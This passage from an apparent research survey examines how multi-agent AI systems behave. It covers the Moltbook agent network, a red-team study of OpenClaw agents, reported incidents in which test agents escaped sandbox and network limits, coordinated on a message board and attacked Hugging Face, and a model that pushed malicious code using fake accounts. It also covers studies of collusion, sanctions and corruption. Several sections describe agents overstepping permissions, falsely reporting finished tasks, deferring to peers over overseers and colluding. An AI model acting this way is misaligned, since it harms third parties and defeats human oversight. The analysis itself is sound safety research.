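A small gap between teams and single agents on ethics doesn't always mean the teams behaved well. GPT-4.1 teams scored about the same as single agents, but only because both scored poorly. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send emails in the right format, so they couldn't work together well enough for a fair comparison.

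Newer models seem to help most when the agents can get the information they need and have to decide what to do with it. Mythos 5 did much better than older models both when agents with incompatible assignments could discover one another's goals and when groups with private facts held all the necessary evidence between them. When a hand-off removes information, a better model has less to work with. All six of Liu's models learned less in a chain, and stronger models still lost ground in harder games. The news task doesn't fully fit this pattern, since the programmers shared their code. Statistical comparisons of team architectures can test such patterns more systematically.

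### Are these only effects of the prompt?

When a model's weights are fixed, an organisation can influence it only through its input, and an agent's role usually exists only as text in its instructions. Asking whether different wording would remove an effect is therefore more useful than asking whether these experiments compare prompts or organisations.

Wording alone can sometimes change what agents do. A sentence about a doctor's experience reversed the choice of treatment, and an instruction to check authorisation prevented nearly all the forbidden actions. Shen and colleagues partly controlled for wording by giving their single consultancy agent the list of roles and asking it to simulate a discussion between them. Mentioning the roles therefore does not explain the gap between teams and single agents, although their instructions still differed in other ways.

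Liu's experiment is the strongest evidence that wording alone does not explain the loss. Most of the loss disappeared when the writer could read the earlier records, even though the request for a note and the note's maximum length stayed the same. Telling writers to include evidence, revise the previous note or keep a structured list of what they knew made little difference.

Changing the wording of agents' instructions can also help without solving the problem. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared 20 units of computing power, and the system cut everyone's share sharply if their requests totalled more than 20. If each agent asked for 8 units, for example, each would get only 2, when all five could have had 4. Telling the agents to put avoiding an overload ahead of their own results reduced the waste, but some still asked for too much and relied on the others to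 cut back.

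## What has been seen in live deployments?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents, the task and the rules. In a live deployment, owners, outsiders and other software can change the conditions while the agents run. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a large public example. Agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, much as people do on Reddit, and people are only supposed to watch.

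*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers Moltbook's first month of activity, which included 148,335 agents, 1,044,201 posts and about 3.2 million comments. Agents typically join through OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory files and a schedule. Using Moltbook doesn't update the model's weights, so upvotes can affect an agent only through what it reads or through its owner, who may keep a popular agent running and switch off an unpopular one.

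### Do upvotes change what agents post?

Feng and colleagues report that agents post more after receiving many upvotes. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They treated a share above 50% as a sign that the agent had responded to the reward. Among agents with more than 5 points of karma, Moltbook's running score for popularity, the average share fell from about 60% for the most popular agents to about 35% for the least popular.

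This ratio can't show that upvotes caused the posting. If upvotes had no effect and an agent's best post were equally likely to be any of its N posts, the ratio would average (N − 1)/(2N). That is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and almost 50% for one with hundreds. If less popular agents also post less, their ratio will be lower for that reason alone.

A ratio of 60%, the top of the range, means only that the best post tended to come early. This may be because early posts faced less competition for votes, or because owners kept successful agents running for longer. For many other agents, the ratio was below the researchers' 50% mark. A proper test would give upvotes to randomly chosen posts and compare what their authors did next with what other authors did.

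The agents also drifted from their personas, the short descriptions on their profiles. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity between posts and persona fell from 0.345 before the best post to 0.256 after it, on a scale where 1 means the same content. But Feng and colleagues did not compare these agents with similar ones that had won no upvotes, and agents' activity moved away from their personas during their first week anyway. Posts also bore little relation to personas from the start, as only 5.8% passed a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and personas would pass.

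A surge in token trading may explain some of the drift. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 machine-formatted posts to create and trade a Moltbook token, 96% of all posts that day. Such posts made up 57% of the month's total. An agent that started posting them after its best post would seem to have abandoned its persona, regardless of how the upvotes affected it.

Other agents complained about the flood. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it in communities unrelated to trading, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from communities that the flood had not reached. Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints as agents enforcing shared norms, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of enforcement. The complaints are compatible with that finding if enforcement means more than objecting. Agents could have downvoted posts,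 but 99.1% of posts never received a downvote.

### How much do the agents respond to one another?

Feng and colleagues' own figures show little exchange between agents. Nobody commented on 65.6% of posts, and reciprocity, the rate at which pairs of agents commented on each other's work, was 2.9%. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days and found similar rates of 59.6% and 3.3%. They cite reciprocity rates of 30% to 60% for human online communities.

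The token posts probably inflate the share of posts without comments, since they give other agents little to discuss. But the author also stayed out of the discussion in 91.4% of the posts that did receive comments. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also found less two-way exchange than on Reddit, and more similarity between communities.

These first weeks might be unrepresentative. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) studies how communities developed distinct ways of writing, using 100 days of data up to 6 May. It attributes the differences to attraction rather than adaptation. If agents join communities that already suit them, a community can acquire its own style without any member changing how it writes. A difference in style between communities is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned from their neighbours.

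Evidence on whether hostility spreads is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise, but a provocative subject could have produced both. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts. They found that negative posts drew more replies, but most were neutral, and they found little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next.

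### Schedules, people and uncertain identities

Some apparently social behaviour results from the agents' schedules. By default, OpenClaw activates an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Moltbook supplies its own checklist, which the agent downloads and follows. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from a few hours to 30 minutes. The share of posts that received a comment then fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because the number of posts grew much faster than the number of comments.

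Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six such changes. They conclude that firm limits change behaviour while general advice has little effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest:

- After Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, average first-day activity fell by 88%. But new agents still averaged 3.57 posts, above the limit of three, and the token flood peaked the next day. Many of the new accounts may have been trading programs that never commented.
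- After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community, such posts fell by 83%. Their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by about 79%.
- A new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and the number of posts fell by 48%. This is better evidence that the checklist matters, although it covers only four days. The same checklist told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

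The timetable doesn't explain the busiest accounts either. Of the 100 most active agents, 99 acted at irregular intervals, often in rapid bursts. One performed 58,995 actions, a median of 0.012 seconds apart, which suggests a script was sending prepared text rather than a model reading and replying.

It is also hard to know who wrote a post, because owners choose an agent's instructions and can tell it what to publish. Feng and colleagues cite work by Ning Li, who used the timing of posts to separate human influence from independent activity and found that people had started many of Moltbook's viral episodes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A striking post is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when left alone, unless someone can check the agent's logs.

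### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had those logs for *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026, they ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, a chat server and persistent memory, and they could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

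The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities as real and passed unsafe practices to one another. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash mentioned that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she had pressed it for some time, it asked her to confirm and then reset its whole email setup, losing access to its mail. Asking her for approval offered little protection because she had no authority over its owner's account.

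The agents also behaved soundly at times, sending routine replies themselves and referring suspicious messages to their owners. The study classes four of its sixteen cases as defensive and describes several attacks that failed. It does not estimate how often agents fail, because it aimed to show that certain failures can happen, which requires only one example.

Shapira and colleagues gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw allows by default, and ignored its advice against letting several people use one agent. People started most of the agents' actions. Even when told to act independently, the agents rarely used the scheduling tools and usually asked for detailed instructions. One agent, told to check email and reply where appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered. These agents were dangerous mainly because they were too compliant, whereas the agents in a later incident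 at OpenAI pursued their goals for days without human direction.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by launching tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got round both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

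Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the events at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

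The test gave agents a strong reason to look for help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be beaten by the permitted route.

The agents then kept going because they were mistaken about the payoffs. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The attack did not improve their scores. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on what it has read about a reward, even when the real reward is different.

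Agents got methods, access and assignments from one another. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the rest. One agent hesitated to run code on an outside company's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

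Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one of them showed that a way in worked. This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats that had succeeded. However, Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% therefore applies only to a small and unusual share of the agents tested. Nobody has compared these agents with others that had the same tasks but no board, so the strength of peer influence remains uncertain.

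Some agents read the board and refused to take part. OpenAI also describes agents that tried to stop others from transferring private data. But according to Axios, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI had switched off several protections that its public products use. In later tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Although this comparison changed several things at once, it shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the system around the model. OpenAI also found that its monitoring system, which was not running on the original tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

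### Did training teach the agents to defer to one another?

OpenAI trains some agents to delegate parts of a task to other agents and to communicate with them. It believes this training generalised, so that agents without permission to communicate started looking for ways to do so. Anderson reports that, more specifically, OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator was important in making them defer to other agents.

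This is plausible because such training rewards an agent for accepting assignments from another agent, and many messages on the board looked like assignments. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. But this might have happened because the model was growing more capable, or because sharing ways to cheat earned higher rewards. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train otherwise similar models with and without the orchestrator tasks and give them the same test, which it has not reported doing.

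The hypothesis concerns weight updates, while the messages on the board influenced agents in context. An accidental reset helps to distinguish these two influences. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server that agents had used to exchange messages, erasing everything they had written. Within days, agents had created new boards, and the agent that started the main one did not know that others were already communicating elsewhere. Erasing the messages removed their influence, but the model still tended to look for help, and the new server still let it leave notes.

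The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions were a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Both motives involve cheating on the test, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the solutions more securely would address the first, and telling agents accurately how scoring works might have prevented the second.

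Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and no access to the internal model, and they were not tasked with investigating the causes in training. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although some agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, in all known cases as small tests.

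### The UK test of Mythos 5 and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one in the other 79. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

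The setting again contributed to the models' behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Other agents seem to have influenced the behaviour less than at OpenAI, but Anderson notes that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created.

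AISI could still run the model, so it replayed the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that the test was sealed off can't fully explain the attacks. Models from other providers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

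Replays have to be simulations to be safe, and a model that recognises this may behave differently from how it would on the open internet. Newer models behaved better in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed more often that they were being tested.

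### What field evidence adds and lacks

A simulation contains only the links and actions that its designers put there, so field evidence can reveal what they missed. OpenAI's engineers did not think of a software package server as a link between agents, but it became the most important one in the incident. Moltbook's designers planned for comments and votes, but hundreds of thousands of token trades took place in a day. Field evidence can also reveal operators' mistakes, such as tasks with no solution, and it shows what happens when agents can affect people who never agreed to take part.

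The evidence from live deployments is much weaker on what caused the behaviour. Moltbook usually changed its instructions for every agent at once, so there was no comparison group. Most of the evidence involves several factors at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, few safeguards and a message board at the same time, and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update involved several changes. The study of German petrol stations could at least compare stations with and without local competitors.

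Rates are also hard to estimate, because investigators study only the incidents that someone noticed. Nobody knows how many similar deployments passed without trouble or how many failures went unseen. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies a lack of monitoring as the common failure in the 2026 incidents. Without monitoring, developers miss the chance to stop an incident and lose much of the evidence of its cause.

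Live experiments could fill part of this gap. Moltbook could, for example, send a new checklist to randomly chosen communities and compare them with the others. Agents that used several communities would make the comparison less clear, but Feng and colleagues found that 85.6% of agents used only one. The largest community would need to be handled separately, because it held 63% of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data.

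## Which rules and institutions change agents' behaviour, and when do they fail?

A rule can block an action, penalise it, or tell agents what to do. OpenAI tried to block its test agents from accessing the internet, while Moltbook's checklists mostly gave agents instructions. A marketplace that wanted kettle shops to stop holding their prices at £20 could use any of these methods. Its software could reject prices above £18, it could fine shops that charge more, or it could ask owners to forbid high prices in their agents' instructions.

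### How trained learners and language models respond to rules

A Q-learning agent that sets prices cannot read, so a written prohibition has no effect on it. A fine deters the agent only after it has broken the rule, usually many times, because each fine lowers its estimate of what the prohibited price earns. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the estimate falls by only about a tenth of the fine. Rejecting the prohibited price outright requires no learning, since it removes that option from the agent's table.

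A language model with fixed weights can obey a rule the first time it reads it, and can respond to a fine before anyone has paid it. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants, for example, became more compliant after reading that another company had been fined. But the effect depends on the wording and on what else the model reads. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that a penalty designed for a perfectly rational seller may not change the behaviour of a language model that is sensitive to its prompt. When software blocks an action, the model reads an error message and may give up, try again or look for another way to do it.

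*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested rules that make invalid actions impossible. In its simulated settlement, inhabitants draw water and mine ore, and a ledger checks every attempted action against the state of the world. When the researchers fed false information to inhabitants that trusted its source, the inhabitants made 5,455 invalid attempts and the ledger refused them all. The ledger also never accepted a false report of finished work, even after a language model replaced the original rule-based inhabitants. But how much work got done depended heavily on the agents.

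A hard limit blocks only the routes its designers have covered. OpenAI's agents looked for a way round their limits and found one, whereas nobody in the settlement was looking for a way round the ledger.

### A stated prohibition against enforced sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one. It used the kind of market in which Lin and colleagues had seen language models divide products between themselves. In this market, known as Cournot competition, two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The firms could not exchange messages.

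The researchers ran six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions, with 90 runs in each:

- The firms had no rule about collusion.
- Their instructions forbade collusion and market division.
- A simple program checked their output and imposed sanctions, starting with a warning. Fines then rose from 35% to 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and a firm could finally face suspension. The program logged every step, and firms that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

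The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rule | Stated prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

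Sanctions lowered the score for all six combinations. The prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms.

Announcing the sanctions was not enough to make the firms compete. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended firms 12 times, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. However, the firms also received a notice every round stating their current status and advising them how to recover it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the information. The researchers had also used earlier trials to choose the fines, partly based on how well they reduced severe market division. The collusion score uses the same measures that the program monitored, so firms could have improved it by learning to avoid detection. The fall in profits partly reflects the fines, so it does not show how much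 customers gained.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for a sanction to deter collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is what the sanction costs the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Holding the price at £20 instead of £16 earns each kettle shop an extra £200 a day. If a daily check has a 25% chance of catching the collusion, the sanction would have to cost at least £800 to offset that gain. If the same check ran only every ten days, each shop would gain £2,000 between checks, and the minimum sanction would rise to £8,000.

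### Three remedies for high prices

A written warning seemed to work better in a September 2026 experiment. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 run both sellers in the two-seller market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had studied. Instructions that told the agents not to undermine profitability produced high prices. Garra then tried three remedies: a warning that the market was monitored, a hidden charge on overpricing, and an extra seller that set random prices around the two-seller competitive level.

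The index below measures price, with 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level.

| Remedy | Average index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden charge | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | −37% | 0 of 7 |

The hidden charge equalled a seller's accumulated overcharge times the chance of detection, and was subtracted from the seller's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and their written plans gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. A language model can therefore respond to a cost that nobody has described to it, if the cost affects the results it reads. Garra based the charge on a theory by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not.

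An extra seller lowers the competitive price even without collusion. Garra allowed for this in the index, but the result still combines ordinary competition with any disruption of the first two sellers' coordination. The gap between the warning and the hidden charge is only suggestive, because the study used one model and seven runs per remedy. A written rule helped here but not in the Cournot market, and the reason is unclear because the models, markets and wording all differed.

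### When penalties come at the wrong time

*Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) combines the replicator equation with a resource that agents can use up. The resource recovers when the share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ), where θ is the rate at which cooperators restore it divided by the rate at which defectors deplete it. If θ is 2, the resource recovers when more than a third of agents cooperate. The paper compares a fine that applies when the resource is abundant with one that applies when it is scarce.

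With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a fine above 2 when the resource is abundant makes full cooperation stable. But universal defection with an exhausted resource is also stable, because the fine no longer applies. Which outcome the population reaches depends on where it starts.

Fining agents for defecting only when a shared resource is scarce can fail to sustain cooperation. The fine makes agents cooperate, so the resource recovers and the fine lapses. Agents then gain by defecting again, and the resource declines until the fine returns. Depending on the size of the fine and the payoffs, the system may keep cycling or settle with the resource in poor condition. Cao and colleagues conclude that penalties should start early. Based on their model, a simpler remedy may be to fine defection whether the resource is scarce or plentiful, and always by more than agents gain from it.

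Delay can cause similar swings even when the rule never changes. Suppose an inspector fines kettle shops whenever two-month-old records show more than 40% of them breaking a rule. Rule-breaking starts at 35%, rises by 10 percentage points in a month without fines, and falls by 10 in a month with them.

1. The inspector sees the old figure of 35% and issues no fines for three months, while rule-breaking climbs to 65%.
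2. The records then show more than 40%, so fines begin and rule-breaking falls. It drops below 40% after three months, but the inspector is still reading about worse months and continues the fines until it reaches 15%.
3. The low figures finally arrive, the fines stop and rule-breaking starts to climb again.

With up-to-date records, rule-breaking would only move between 35% and 45%.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out how much delay a system can tolerate. In this model, x is the share of agents breaking the rule, a is what they gain, C is the punishment and p is the chance of punishment, which depends on the value of x at a time Δ earlier:

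dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

The share settles at a steady level, x*, only if the delay is shorter than

Δ_c = π / [2C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*)]

where p′(x*) is how sharply the chance of punishment rises around that level. In Itkin's main example, the limit is 0.47 units of time. If the response were half as sharp, the limit would be about 0.88. A sudden crackdown is therefore more likely to cause swings than a gradual one. Beyond the limit, the swings stay bounded.

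Itkin also simulated 240 agents in a network. Agents that reacted immediately to the current level of alarm were stable without a delay, but with a delay of eight steps or more, rule-breaking passed 40% at some point in the second half of 96% of runs. This happened in 66% of runs with Q-learning agents at a delay of 20 steps, and never with agents that followed a fixed policy. Remembering past punishments seems to help, although the Q-learners were often unstable even without a delay. Itkin did not test language models. In the Cournot experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average.

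### Markets as a way to organise agents

Some researchers use payments to organise agents rather than to restrain them. In *Economy of Minds*, a Harvard-based project, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let agents compete for the right to take each step of a task. All the agents ran on the same model with fixed weights, but each had its own instructions, a fixed bid and a stock of virtual money.

At each step, the agents that judge themselves suitable bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver then bids 5, and the finished task pays 8. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the solver, while the solver pays 5 and receives 8, so both gain 3. The planner earns money because it left the task in a state that the solver was willing to pay for.

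Every agent pays rent between tasks. The system removes bankrupt agents, adds altered copies of rich ones, and fills gaps with corrected versions of agents that failed. This is selection, with a language model writing the new variants. Each new agent bids slightly more than its competitors, so it gets at least one chance to act.

On a set of maths problems, the group's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent running the same Llama model without the group's limits on tools and output. The results on financial research are more favourable, and they include tests in which the researchers removed parts of the system.

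| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected replacements for failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction reduced the gain by 4.5 percentage points, far less than removing either source of new agents did. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from selection rather than bidding. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the groups had only 10 to 17 agents and that people still wrote the rules.

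Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports that assigning work by auction gave more accurate results than instructing a model to assign it, at a similar cost. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices, language models ended up further from the competitive outcome than people do. So market rules that coordinate people well may not work as well for agents.

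### Institutions that agents make themselves

Agents can also develop rules that nobody gave them. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), groups of five coding agents rebuilt programs while sharing one machine for running code. Each agent had its own deadline and 1,000 credits. The agents bid for time on the machine, could send private messages, and then voted on the order in which they would use it. Their instructions were to base this decision mainly on the bids.

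In more than 1,500 recorded task attempts across eight models, the newer and larger models added rules of their own. They repaid favours, protected their reputations, agreed to take turns and settled ties by task number. With Claude Opus 5, 19% of negotiation rounds involved reciprocity and 30% involved reputation. Smaller and older models mostly relied on conventions such as letting the shortest job go first.

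When Kumar and colleagues limited GLM-5.3's memory to a single round, reciprocity fell from 18% of rounds to zero and coalition-building from 27% to zero. This is partly expected, because an agent cannot repay a favour it doesn't remember. Even with memory, some relationships later broke down into bidding wars. They have not established whether these informal rules helped the group as a whole. The percentages also depend on how language models classified the conversations.

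In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a version of GovSim write laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of groups with laws finished all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without.

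The agents often proposed expelling a member to reduce demand but rarely voted for it. In a separate test, a law passed in 8% of votes when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and in 55% when the removal would come later. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate this difference. A group's decision can thus depend on how the ballot presents a law as well as on what the law does. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units to share raised survival in the scarce setting to 27.5%, mostly without expulsions.

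### How institutions fail

Rules that reward a measurable activity can encourage agents to score well on the measure without doing the work it is meant to track. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) discusses a journal in which agents earn the right to publish by reviewing other papers. Agents could earn that right by writing superficial reviews or approving one another's work. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but the second group of reviewers would also need checking.

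Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. One condition for relief from sanctions in *Institutional AI* was that the concentration index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, be 0.65 or less. Two firms with 77% and 23% of a market would meet this condition, with an index of 0.646. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to exploit such limits.

Agents can also escape a bad record by changing their identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) shows in an economic model that reputation restrains agents less when they can easily get a new identity and quickly rebuild a good reputation. Punishing others can also be a social dilemma. In the game used in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), every token of punishment costs the punisher a token, so each agent may prefer to leave punishment to others.

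Capture occurs when those with authority use it for themselves or their allies. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested six models in a hierarchy where agents could become managers. When the job carried a salary, five of the six traded private favours. Claude also did so without a salary, and its rate rose only from 20.0 to 23.8 deals per 100 agent-rounds when one was added. GPT-4o made no deals in either case. A test without the salary would have missed the problem in most of the other models. Some deals may have been ordinary leadership, since a corrupt bargain is hard to tell from a useful compromise.

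Informal agreements between agents can undermine formal rules. In *SCARCE*, the operator had specified an auction, but private agreements partly replaced it. Two agents that agreed to take turns no longer had to outbid each other, which resembles bid-rigging. Some coalitions gave slots to their own members when outsiders had similar claims. An agent could also give up a better slot to keep a promise, although its owner had never approved the deal.

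### Better institutions or better agents?

Törnberg argues that aligning each model will not be enough, because the rules between agents affect what they do together. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) offers some evidence from six models placed in simulated governments. The governments divided authority in three different ways, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which were simplified templates and did not represent real countries. The figures below are the shares of runs in which another language model found at least one serious breach of the rules.

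| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. That exception is important because failure rates under the socialist template ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model, a wider range than any single model showed across the three templates. The worst template also differed between GPT-5-mini and Claude. Most figures are based on only about ten runs.

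*Agent Bazaar* (2026) makes a stronger case for training. In its simulated markets, firms could cut prices until the market collapsed, and one dishonest seller could pose as many. Instructing agents to reflect on their choices helped but became unreliable in harder conditions. A 9-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.79 for economic alignment, higher than any of the much larger frontier models tested. A firm run by the trained model also stabilised the market for untrained competitors. However, the model's success in the type of market it trained on does not show how it would behave under different rules.

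In earlier tests by Vaid, Claude Opus 5.5 kept to rules that several OpenAI models broke. Shen and colleagues had found ethics gaps between teams and single agents, but most of these gaps were smaller with a newer model. The best evidence that institutions change behaviour is still the Cournot experiment, where sanctions reduced collusion in every combination without changing any model's weights.

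The practical approach depends partly on who controls the agents. A company that owns all its agents can retrain them as well as change their rules, but a marketplace cannot retrain its sellers' agents and has to rely on rules that work for models it did not choose.

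## How can behaviour be worked out from the structure of a system?

A marketplace operator who cannot retrain the sellers' agents would benefit from knowing how they will respond to a rule before introducing it. If the operator already knows the payoff of each action, the replicator equation can help. If not, the operator can estimate the payoffs by simulation and then look for an equilibrium, a method known as empirical game-theoretic analysis. Another option is a causal influence diagram, which maps how variables affect each other and shows which ones an agent might benefit from influencing. It can be drawn without knowing the payoffs.

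### Building a payoff table from simulations

Game theory usually starts from payoffs that somebody has written down, but nobody can write them down for agents that bargain at length or read long documents. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) argues that language models are too opaque for formal analysis of the games they play, so researchers have to run them repeatedly and study the results. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work on this approach. It has five steps:

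1. Choose a few candidate strategies. Each is a complete policy, such as a pricing rule, a trained network, or a language model with a particular set of instructions.
2. Simulate the combinations of strategies many times and average what each strategy earns.
3. Put the averages in a payoff table and solve it for an equilibrium.
4. Search for a new strategy that would earn more against that equilibrium.
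5. Add the new strategy to the table and repeat until the search finds nothing much better.

Suppose simulations of two strategies, A and B, give these average payoffs.

| | Other agent uses A | Other agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 10 | 4 |
| Agent uses B | 12 | 2 |

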